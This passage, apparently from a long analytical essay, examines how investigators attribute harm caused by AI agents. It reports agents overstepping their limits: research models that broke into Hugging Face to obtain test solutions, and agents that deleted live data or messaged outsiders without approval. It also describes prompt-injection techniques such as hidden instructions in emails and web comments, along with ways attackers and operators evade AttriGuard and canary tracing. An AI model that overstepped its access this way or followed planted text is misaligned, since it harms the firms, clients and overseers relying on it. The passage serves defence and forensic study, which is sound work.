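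A hijack makes the model's answer even less reliable, because the planted text may still be in the model's input when the investigator questions it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a defence that records the source of each detail in a tool call, warns that agents sometimes follow an instruction in something they have read but say the detail came from the user. An investigator who believed such an answer would wrongly accuse the employee.

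*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to consider an agent's explanation of its own actions. Larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would change their own decision about it. But one way of prompting them produced explanations that looked more like human reasoning and were less faithful to the model's behaviour. An explanation is best used as a lead. If the agent names a particular email, the investigator can rerun the agent without that email and see whether it still acts the same way.

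### A test for a single action

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment and runs it before each tool call. It classifies a call as "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given the steps so far, and as "observation-driven" if the agent would make it only because untrusted material influenced the agent beyond what the task warrants.

Ideally, the test would measure how much more likely the call becomes when the outside text can steer the agent:

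control effect = log P(call, with the text as received) − log P(call, with the same facts but no steering)

If the agent would send the phishing message with probability 0.60 in the first condition and 0.01 in the second, the control effect is ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1. For a message the employee requested, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85, which gives about 0.06. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard makes a simpler comparison:

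1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A second model rewrites everything the agent's tools have returned. It turns command-like data into plain description and direct orders into reports of what the text states. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons given for acting.
3. AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same task and the same record of earlier actions, but with the rewritten material. Keeping the earlier actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for harmless reasons.
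4. If the rerun doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the rerun produces an identical call, AttriGuard allows it. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and goes on with the user's task.

The agent still works from the original text because rewriting loses useful detail. In a test where an agent acted on the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6 percent under the normal procedure.

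He and colleagues tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, the test that CAISI also used. The table gives results for two of their four models.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, average of four standard attacks | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
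| Average time per task under attack | 11.5 s | 32.4 s | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |
| Input tokens per task under attack | 11,924 | 12,804 | 22,770 | 45,419 |

The defence roughly triples the waiting time and doubles the amount of text that Llama processes. Gemini's total hardly rises, because an undefended Gemini uses many tokens carrying out the attacker's task.

Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked succeeded more often. With 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, they succeeded in 4 cases against Gemini and 6 against Llama. Three other defences each let through 18 to 50 of the same cases on Gemini. In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the planted goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. A newer model would not remove that weakness in AttriGuard's test, though the success rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models date from 2024 and 2025.

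### Applying the test to the office agent

Suppose the office agent, while handling the week's meetings, proposes to send a client the link to "meeting notes". AttriGuard rewrites the hidden instruction as a report that some text asks for messages to everyone the firm is due to meet, then reruns the agent. If the agent now answers the polite enquiry but sends no links, the original call was observation-driven. If the employee had typed the order, the agent would send the links in the rerun too, and AttriGuard would class the call as intent-supported.

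A fault of the model has no category of its own. In the mix-up where the agent sends one client another's contract, the call may look intent-supported if the agent repeats the mistake in the rerun, although the employee never wanted it. If the agent happens to choose the right client in the rerun, the judging model may block the original call, and an investigator could wrongly suspect an injection. Repeating both versions many times would help, since a mistake unrelated to the outside text should occur about equally often in each.

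The breadth of the employee's request is another difficulty. AttriGuard doesn't aim to cover cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as a request to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. He and colleagues removed such cases from their experiments, along with attacks that involve no tool use. The employee's request to take care of anything to do with the week's meetings comes close to such a case. A planted request that resembles ordinary meeting business is more likely to get past the test than an order to send out the firm's bank details.

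### Influence and permission

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) object in *Influence Is Not Authority* that honest work also depends on what an agent reads. For example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer determines where the money goes, but the user chose the recipient. Planted text that makes the agent pay Mallory instead also determines where the money goes. A measure of influence may detect outside influence in both payments, although the user permitted only the one to Alice.

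He and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their definition allows facts to come from outside material, and their rewriting is meant to keep details such as account numbers. The dispute is therefore whether their measurements follow the definition.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases in which an agent sends money, sends an email, or adds someone to a calendar event or to Slack. In each, they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool's answer and kept the permission, the action and its effect the same. They scored the cases with a signal modelled on the defence CausalArmor, which removes each source in turn to estimate how much it supports the action. The lower the score, the more the action looks like an attack. Moving the detail was harmless, but it lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 when a Llama model did the scoring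 and 1.01 when a Gemma model did. Changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory, lowered the score by an average of only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma.

The signal responds to attacks, but it responds about twice as strongly to an innocent look-up. A cut-off strict enough to avoid flagging any authorised action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

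The researchers tested AttriGuard separately, with 240 runs for each kind of action. It blocked 47.1 percent of the authorised actions and 36.3 percent of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that AttriGuard was better at stopping unauthorised actions. The main cause was the rule that lets an identical call through without review, which passed 138 of the unauthorised calls and 70 of the authorised ones. The judging model blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66 percent of the authorised ones.

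These figures are hard to reconcile with a zero attack success rate, but the two studies set different problems. Many attacks in AgentDojo ask for something unrelated to the user's task, whereas a payment to Mallory differs from a payment to Alice only in the recipient. Ahad and colleagues also had agents work through 14 complete tasks. When conflicting outside text was present, AttriGuard reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised effect from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. But it also blocked nine authorised actions in those runs, and each time the user lost the intended result, so a block doesn't prove that anyone exceeded their permission.

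A causal test therefore needs a separate check of permission. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the software should record what kind of act the user has authorised, for whom and for what purpose. Surapani and colleagues add that this record must stay with the task until the final action, because sub-agents may summarise or drop it. An investigator can then combine the results of the causal test and the permission check.

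| | The user permitted the act | The user did not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text drove the act | Ordinary delegated work, such as looking up Alice's account | Probably a hijack |
| Outside text did not drive the act | Ordinary obedience, or a malicious order | Probably a fault of the model |

When an order is malicious, the user wanted the act and no outside text caused it, so checking for those two things won't expose the malice. The investigator has to compare the order with what the firm allows its employees to do. If the user owns the whole system, that comparison doesn't help, and the order is wrong only because it harms others.

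### Persuasion without a command

Both checks rely on the agent's information being true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that some manipulation contains no recognisable command and works by changing what the agent believes about its situation. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An honest email would look the same. The difference is whether the approval exists, which can't be determined from the wording.

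The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email the clause claimed that the agent had authority to act, and in the other it was neutral. Two injection detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Neither detector saw the user's instructions, which are needed to tell whether a claim of authority is false, so better training on emails alone would probably not have helped much.

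They also argue that no policy can solve the problem completely. Suppose the approval is real in one situation and false in another, and the agent can't tell them apart when it has to decide. It must then act with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out the attack with probability p when the approval is false, and fails the honest applicant with probability 1 − p when it is real. The two error rates add to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

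The argument applies only where the agent can't check the claim. An agent that can look up approvals in the firm's records, or ask the head of department, has evidence to tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable situations must always exist, so the proof is weaker than their title suggests. A causal test has the same limit, because a false statement is still false after AttriGuard has rewritten it in neutral language.

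It isn't obvious whether an agent that acts on false reasons was hijacked or judged badly. An investigator can ask separately whether somebody set out to deceive the agent and whether the agent could have discovered the truth. Suppose an agent paid a refund because of a false claim that it had been approved. If the approval was missing from records the agent could read, the agent was deceived and also judged badly. If it had no way to check, it is more useful to ask why anyone let it pay refunds on unverified claims. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents' stored memories. A model can't verify a claim of authority from the text that contains it, so software outside the model should control which actions the claim can authorize.

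Agents also judge badly when nobody deceives them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for both a task the agent was allowed to do and a message to an outsider that its user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent and zero. These cases would look like hijacks under the table above, because the colleague's email prompted a message the user hadn't approved. But calling them hijacks would wrongly accuse the colleague of being an attacker.

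### How much an alarm proves

A hijack detector's alarm can be strong evidence after a known harm but weak evidence in routine monitoring if hijacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a hijack, and a detector catches 99 percent of hijacks but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of other sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it will raise on average about one correct alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms will be correct. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in detecting any rare event.

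An investigator looks only at sessions that ended in harm. Hijacks make up a larger share of these than of all sessions, because most innocent sessions end harmlessly. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 62 of 72 reported incidents in which agents caused real-world harm had no attacker, and 2 were prompt injections. The rough odds of an injection are therefore 2 to 70 before anyone consults the detector. The detector's alarm is 99 times as likely after a hijack as otherwise, so an alarm raises the odds to 198 to 70, a probability of about 74 percent.

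Public reports are not a random sample, and some of the 62 incidents may have involved planted text that nobody found. Data loss, which made up 32 of the 72 incidents, is a common accident, but a link to a working phishing page justifies a much stronger initial suspicion of an attacker. Security research, by contrast, could make prompt injection seem more common than it is. Wang and colleagues also counted 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injections.

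The detector's error rates may also be different in sessions that end in harm. These sessions are often unusual in other ways, so false alarms may be more common than in routine traffic. In the matched cases that Ahad and colleagues built, AttriGuard blocked authorised actions at least as often as unauthorised ones, so a block would not have been evidence of a hijack.

### Running it again

An investigator who suspects a particular email can restore the agent to its earlier state, remove the email and run the agent again to see whether its behavior changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that only such an experiment can separate a cause from something that was merely present. Reading the transcript is a poor substitute. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language-model judges on a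 2025 benchmark identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 percent of the time.

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that does the damage. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The method reruns the agent many times from each step to find the last point where a fresh decision could still have prevented the outcome. In the office case, that point would probably come before the agent looked up the clients' names.

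One rerun proves little, because the model's output is partly random. Shah notes that commercially hosted models vary even with the randomness setting at zero, since the way a provider groups requests affects the arithmetic. If an email hijacks an agent a quarter of the time, the chance that four reruns all show no hijack is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, so an investigator who stopped after four could easily rule out the email by mistake.

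The agent's environment in a rerun can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing reruns only with each other would have missed the error. The task ended with the same result in every run, so the differences might not have mattered here.

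Exact reproduction is often impossible, so it makes more sense to compare how often the mistake occurs with and without the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents and gave nearly every rebuild a control that lacked only that cause. For an injection, the control replaced the injected text with neutral text of the same length. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1 percent of control runs. In the Replit rebuild, the models deleted the live data in about half of the sessions in which the tests shared a database with the live site, and in none of the 15 control sessions.

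An investigator can use these rates to estimate whether the email caused a particular harmful act. If an agent sends the phishing links in 30 percent of runs with the email and 1 percent without it, 1,000 runs with the email would produce about 300 harmful acts, and about 10 of those would have occurred anyway. The email would be the cause in roughly 97 percent of the harmful runs. This is better evidence than a detector's alarm, but it depends on how closely the investigator has recreated the original conditions.

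For injections, the model version is an important part of those conditions. The five current models failed to reproduce 11 of the 12 incidents in one group of prompt-injection rebuilds. They also didn't reproduce the transfer from Grok's wallet, though Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, did. An investigator who tested only a current model might conclude that the planted text was harmless, when a later version had learned to ignore it. A firm therefore needs to record which version its agent was using, and the vendor needs to keep that version available.

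A successful experiment can still point to the wrong cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, credits any change that prevents the failure and acknowledges that such a change need not identify the earliest cause. Removing the outsider's email would have prevented the phishing, but so would removing the calendar or the employee's request. The investigator has to choose which changes to test, and the experiment can't show which cause was anybody's fault or who wrote the email. An employee who wanted an excuse could have sent it from a private account.

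## Tracing the operator and the author of the injected text

An investigator who knows that a planted email caused the office agent's phishing must still identify who was involved. People outside the firm may not know whose agent sent the messages, so the investigator has to make two searches. One traces the harm back to the operator's account with the model vendor, and the other uses the operator's logs to trace the planted email back to the injector.

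In the office example, finding the operator is easy because the phishing messages come from the firm's own address. It would be much harder if the agent had posted comments under an invented name or telephoned people with a synthetic voice. Either way, the search leads to the firm, which meant no harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that when planted text redirects an agent, the operator's account remains responsible for the session, although the outside attacker is the immediate cause. An investigator who stops at the account may therefore accuse an operator who is also a victim.

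### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to find even the operator. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym with the usual safeguards reduced. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke in to get them. OpenAI had asked for hacking inside the test, but nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. Although the agents left notes for one another, there is no sign that an outsider planted any instruction. The failure originated with the models, so investigators looking for a person who had injected instructions would have found nobody.

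Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and had informed the police, but it didn't know which model was involved. It suggested that the agent ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

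The traffic alone did not identify its source, because the agents had gone through other people's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and worked from there. Anyone who followed the traffic back would have reached that customer, who was also a victim. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services.

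Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's system. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The logs recorded the agents' actions in detail, but such a record does not necessarily identify who ran them.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them, and it then reported that its own evidence included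 the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was therefore a clue to the source, but it could have meant instead that the intruder had also broken into OpenAI. It became convincing only alongside the matching credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its models were responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

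Chocron and colleagues use the case to illustrate a gap between the victim's records and the vendor's. The victim can see what an agent does to its systems, but not which model or account is behind it. The vendor has the model's inputs and outputs and knows which account pays for them, but can't see what the agent does in the outside world. A vendor would normally have to find one customer's session among many, but OpenAI had an advantage because it was also the operator and knew from its own alarm where to look.

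### A marker for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of records. It involves the victim, the agent, the operator, the vendor that hosts the model, and an authority that acts for victims, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The authority gives the agent something distinctive to read, and the vendor then searches its logs for it.

1. The victim reports the agent to the authority, which works out how to reach it. If the agent answers messages or calls, the authority can simply reply. Otherwise it has to predict which page or system the agent will visit next and place the markers there.
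2. The authority records the time at which the agent reads the markers.
3. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to each participating vendor, since it doesn't know which one hosts the model.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those containing enough of the markers. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for legal action.

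The simplest marker, which the paper calls a lexical canary, is an unusual string, such as a made-up returns number in a message to a sales agent. Any long passage that is unique within the time window also works, so a victim who has already written to the agent may be able to use a sentence from their own message.

A malicious operator can defeat marker strings by having another program reword everything before it reaches the vendor. To handle this, the researchers developed semantic canaries, which are properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. A single property is not enough to identify anyone, since many callers are angry, for example. The authority therefore draws up a list of properties, secretly picks a few and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor reports a match when it finds enough of the chosen properties.

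The secrecy of the choice matters because the operator may know the whole list. Suppose the list has 28 properties, the authority picks 5, and the vendor requires 4 for a match. The operator escapes by removing at least 2 of the chosen 5. If it removes 7 properties at random, its chance of success is:

1 − [C(21,5) + 7 × C(21,4)] / C(28,5) ≈ 0.37

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A 37 percent chance of escape is quite good for the operator, but to be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 25 of the 28 properties. The authority chooses properties that matter to the agent's task, so removing that many should leave the agent with little it can use.

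### How well the markers worked

Marker strings worked very well when nobody tried to remove them. The vendor's search recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a test server's replies. Some agents first have another model extract the useful parts of a web page. This step removed some strings, but each visible string charted in the paper still got through more than 60 percent of the time.

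The researchers tested meaning-based markers on synthetic conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent solving hacking exercises. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the search found when the authority used five markers. "Reworded" means the operator rephrased everything without knowing the list. "Replaced" means the operator knew the list and changed every listed property it noticed.

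| Setting | Markers needed | Found, no evasion | Found, reworded | Found, replaced | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The protocol withstands adaptive transformations, as the paper's abstract states, for web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. It hardly does so for conversations at these settings, where an operator who knew the list escaped about four times in five. Using more markers helps. With nine, the search found 84.7 percent of the altered conversations in one test, and the alterations removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages.

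An operator that also knows how many markers the vendor requires can discard any input with that many listed properties. This always prevents a match, but ordinary inputs have these properties too. At stricter settings than those in the table, the operator would have to discard 84.0 percent of unmarked conversations, 45.9 percent of web pages and 42.7 percent of hacking sessions. Someone running a mass scam could hardly ignore most of the victims, though a spy with one valuable target might accept losing that much input.

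The false matches are a bigger problem than the paper's summary suggests. If 100,000 conversations are active during the time window, an error rate of 1.5 percent produces about 1,500 innocent matches. An authority that can reach the agent again could repeat the search with fresh markers. If the errors were independent, a second round would leave about 22 innocent accounts and a third would probably leave none, while the right account would match in all three rounds about 90 percent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because an account whose conversations naturally contain many of the properties could keep matching.

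The results for web pages and hacking exercises may also be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyse. The researchers didn't run a comparison with equal lengths.

### Whom the search will miss

The protocol can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor has a log of it. Chocron and colleagues reply that even serious criminals use hosted models because they are more capable, and cite the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But a criminal who expects a search can switch to a less capable model on their own hardware.

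A firm whose agent was hijacked has no reason to hide, so a plain marker string should be enough for a vendor to find its account. The accounts that vendors find will therefore include a disproportionate number of hijacked or careless operators, which is another reason to treat a match as the start of an investigation rather than a finding of guilt.

The method also depends heavily on vendors, who have to store inputs with account details, search them honestly and keep the request secret from the operator. If the agent has already stopped, the authority can't show it anything new. The office agent sends its phishing messages in one batch, so a search would work only if a recipient had replied and the agent had read the reply.

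The same search also threatens privacy, because it could reveal who sent an agent to read a page about an illness or a banned political party. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, keep records of them for audit, and run the search inside the vendor so that the authority never sees unrelated sessions. How well these safeguards work depends on which bodies count as authorised. A false match could also expose an innocent customer's account unless the vendor reviews the match first.

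Like an injector, the authority reaches the model by placing text where the agent will read it. A marker needn't contain any instruction, but working several properties into a page changes the page and could affect an innocent user's task. Defenses against untrusted text can also destroy markers. In one test, a privacy filter with no information about the protocol let through 87 percent of identifiers in visible text but only 24 percent of those in a page's hidden metadata. An honest firm that cleans its agent's input may therefore become harder to trace.

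### From the log to the injector

Once the investigator has found the operator, they can start looking for the injector in the operator's logs. The most useful record is the one showing where each piece of the agent's input came from. This record identifies the document that contained the injected text, but the investigator needs other records to connect that document to a person.

Suppose the office agent read its hidden instruction in a comment on a supplier's website. The provenance record gives the page's address and the time of the visit. The website's records show which account posted the comment, and the account's login records give an email address and the internet address of a computer, which may belong to another victim. Each step requires help from a different company, and some companies will insist on a court order.

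| Record | Who holds it | What it can add | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of the input | Operator or developer | Which email, page or file contained the text | Exists only if someone built it into the agent |
| The planted email | Operator's mail service | The sending account and servers | Until somebody deletes it |
| Page history | Wiki, code-sharing site or publishing system | Which account added the text, and when | Wikis and code repositories normally keep every version; a plain web page keeps none |
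| Comment account | Platform that carries the comment | Email address and logins | The platform decides, and may keep logins for less time than the comment |
| Web server log | Site owner or hosting company | Address of the computer that changed the page | Often only days or weeks |
| Hosting or domain account | Hosting company or domain registrar | Customer's name and payment details | While the account is open, and often for some time afterwards |
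| Vendor's log | Model vendor | The text as the model received it | A limited period that depends on the vendor and the contract |

No common rule sets these periods, so the investigator should start by asking everyone on the list to preserve what they have. The operator should also save the text itself, not just its web address, because the injector can delete the comment an hour later, and a website can show one text to agents and another to people. A public web archive may have a copy, but only if it saved the page while the text was there.

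If the injector broke into the supplier's website, the page, domain and hosting bill will carry the name of the supplier, who is also a victim. An unfamiliar login just before the text appeared would support the supplier's claim of a break-in. Site owners should save a copy of the planted text and their logs before removing the text.

Account names often don't reveal who is behind them, as Zscaler found with the $3 licence scam. Tracing where the money or data goes may work better, because an injector who wants either has to give the agent somewhere to send it. A payment address or a server that collects stolen passwords is harder to disown than a throwaway account, although the injector may have stolen the server too.

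### The Trojan horse defence

Even complete records can mislead if someone has staged the evidence. A guilty operator may plant an injection as an excuse, and an injector may choose a particular firm's agent so that the firm takes the blame. Criminal courts have faced a similar problem since 2003 with the "Trojan horse defence". The defendant accepts that their computer was involved in the crime but says an outsider controlled it through a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one.

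The best-known case is *R v Caffrey*, which Pinsent Masons describes as the UK's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act. In September 2001, an attack overwhelmed the Port of Houston's web server. Both sides agreed that it came from the home computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset. The prosecution argued that Caffrey, whose girlfriend was American, had been aiming at a chat-room user who had insulted the United States, and had hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said that hackers had used a Trojan to launch the attack and plant the evidence.

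The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reports that investigators found attack tools on the computer but no trace of a Trojan. The central question was whether a Trojan could have erased itself. The prosecution's expert said no such technology existed, but the jury acquitted Caffrey after three hours. The expert said afterwards that he had hoped to show an intruder would have left traces.

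*The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) compares this trial with three others from the same period. Two were British cases about indecent images of children. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Karl Schofield after an expert found a Trojan on his computer and concluded that it was responsible for the images. In Julian Green's case, a defence expert found eleven Trojans. The prosecution disputed the expert's conclusions but offered no evidence, apparently because the computer's history meant that someone else could have planted the images.

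In the American case, Eugene Pitts, an accountant in Alabama, blamed a virus for more than $630,000 of income missing from his tax returns. The jury acquitted him, even though the virus had not affected any of the returns he prepared for clients.

So the defence succeeded whether or not a Trojan was found. Schofield had the strongest evidence, because an expert linked a particular program to the images. Caffrey had only a possibility that the prosecution couldn't exclude. Brenner and colleagues suspect that the public's ignorance of computers made such stories easier to believe. They advise prosecutors to test whether any malware on the machine could have done what the defendant claims and, if they find no malware, to look for tools that could have erased it. They also recommend questioning the suspect closely about the story and showing, if true, that the defendant knew how to protect a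 computer and had done so.

### How the defence failed in *R v F*

*R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) describes a recent English trial in which a hacking defence failed. Ali was the expert witness on hacking. Police had found indecent images of children on the defendant's iPhone and Android phone, and he said that someone had hacked the phones.

Ali first asked whether the claim was plausible. An attacker would have needed previously unknown flaws in two operating systems, and such flaws sell for millions of dollars. A phone bill seemed to show activity while the defendant was in custody, but this was a result of how the network adds up data use. Ali then searched copies of both phones for signs of compromise and found them only on the iPhone. He attributed them to the defendant's browsing about security tools.

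Ali also traced the images to a group on the messaging service Telegram that the defendant had asked to join. The app had automatically downloaded most of what the group's members shared, but Ali concluded that the defendant had probably copied some of the images intentionally. At trial, the defendant accepted that nobody had hacked him and said instead that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The prosecutor replied that the defendant had asked for images over Christmas, when he would have been at home, and that he changed his story whenever a defence failed. The jury convicted him on every count.

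The absence of malware was part of the evidence in both trials, but it had not been enough to convict Caffrey. In F's case, prosecutors could also explain how the files reached the phones, and F had abandoned his original claim.

### Testing a claim that someone hijacked the agent

Almost any operator can plausibly claim that its agent was hijacked. F's claim was less plausible because hacking his phones would have required rare and expensive tools, whereas anyone can send an email with instructions in white text, and researchers have shown many times that agents obey such text. An injection can also leave no trace, like Caffrey's supposed Trojan, if the software didn't save what the agent read.

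Suppose an employee wants to steal the clients' passwords. The employee writes the hidden instruction, emails it to the firm from a private account, and then gives the agent its usual vague task. The log contains a real injection, and a causal test correctly shows that the email produced the phishing. Only tracing the email's author can expose the employee. The evidence could be a draft on the employee's laptop, a payment for the website that collected the passwords, or an earlier trial run of the same text. If the same email had reached dozens of unrelated firms, the employee's claim of innocence would be much more believable.

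Evidence of who benefited is weaker. A supposed injection that only ever helps the operator is suspicious, as was a virus that altered only Pitts's own tax returns. But an injector who wants to frame a firm could make the injection appear to help it. For example, a competitor might plant an instruction that makes the firm's agent copy the competitor's price list, then remove the instruction and complain of theft.

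A firm framed for the harm needs a record that neither it nor the injector could have altered. The vendor's log can provide one, since it contains the text the model received, with the time and the account. The firm should ask the vendor to preserve the log before anyone has settled who will pay for the damage. The log would show that the firm didn't invent the injection afterward, but it couldn't rule out that someone at the firm had planted it.

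## Criminal law and the person who planted the instruction

Suppose investigators trace the office agent's phishing to a man who wrote the hidden text, emailed it to the firm and set up the page that collected the passwords. A prosecutor must still identify an offence, show which of his acts amounted to it, and prove the state of mind it requires.

If the person who planted the instruction logged in to a client's account with a stolen password, that was ordinary hacking, however he got the password. His plan to deceive the clients was probably also fraud. In the United States, wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using interstate electronic communications, and the schemer need not write the messages himself. It is less clear whether hijacking the agent was also a crime. The answer matters if the police catch him before he has used a password, or if the planted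 instruction did all the harm, for example by making the agent delete the firm's files.

### Whether the injector accessed the mailbox

Most offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, depend on "access". The best known applies to anyone who deliberately enters a computer without permission, or "exceeds authorized access", and gets information by doing so. The computer must be "protected", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. A related offence covers access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value.

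Sending the email was probably not unauthorised access in itself. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) discusses a case in which a union's email campaign disrupted the network of Pulte Homes. An appeals court dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorised access, because the company had not sufficiently alleged that the union lacked permission to email it. A firm that accepts email from strangers gives them similar permission.

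The prosecutor would therefore have to show that the injector accessed the mailbox and calendar through the agent. Albert and colleagues doubt that this argument would succeed, because in an indirect injection an innocent third party unintentionally does the accessing. They also suggest that a court could treat the user as a mere conduit for the attacker, at least when the attacker knows that a model will be trained on the planted text. They call this a novel theory that a court might not accept.

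The next element is authorisation, which the Supreme Court considered in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His department's policy forbade such searches, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not matter. The Court described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area of it.

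In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an undergraduate essay in the *Cornell Policy Review*, Khanna finds a gap in the law. The injector only plants text in his own content, so he doesn't enter any restricted system himself, and the agent enters only systems it is authorized to use. Khanna writes that the attack therefore succeeds "without any actor technically exceeding their authorized access".

This argument proves too much, because it would also excuse SQL injection, which Khanna treats as illegal. Someone who types a database command into a web form has no login to the database, but the website's software does, and it passes the command on using its own credentials. Every gate is open to the software, yet lawyers regard the person who typed the command as the intruder. Van Buren also had a right to use the database he searched, whereas the person who planted the instruction has no right to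 open the firm's mailbox. The gate is therefore down for him if the agent's entry counts as his, which *Van Buren* doesn't settle.

The comparison with SQL injection comes from Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He writes mainly about users who get round a chatbot's content limits, for example to obtain malicious code. He argues that these limits are code-based gates, so deliberately bypassing them is unauthorised access. He adds that a prompt's wording can reveal intent, as when it ends in a string of symbols designed to manipulate the model. His argument supports the idea that a sentence can be a hacking tool, but it is less helpful for deciding who accessed the system, because his users type the prompts in themselves.

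Even for those users, Albert and colleagues find the law uncertain. Some passages in *Van Buren* can be read to require that a person enter a forbidden area. On that reading, someone who gets secrets out of a model would not be guilty, because they resemble a thief who talks through a closed door and fools the person inside into revealing them. Other passages can be read to require only that a person obtain information from a forbidden area, which would make the thief guilty.

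Either way, the injector must obtain information. An injector who makes the agent forward payslips to him clearly does. But in the phishing case, he never saw the firm's calendar and got the passwords from the clients. The fraud version of the offence fits this case better, because the use of a trusted mail account may count as something of value, but it also requires access.

### Sending a command that does damage

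Another offence in the same Act, which does not depend on access, applies to a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation.

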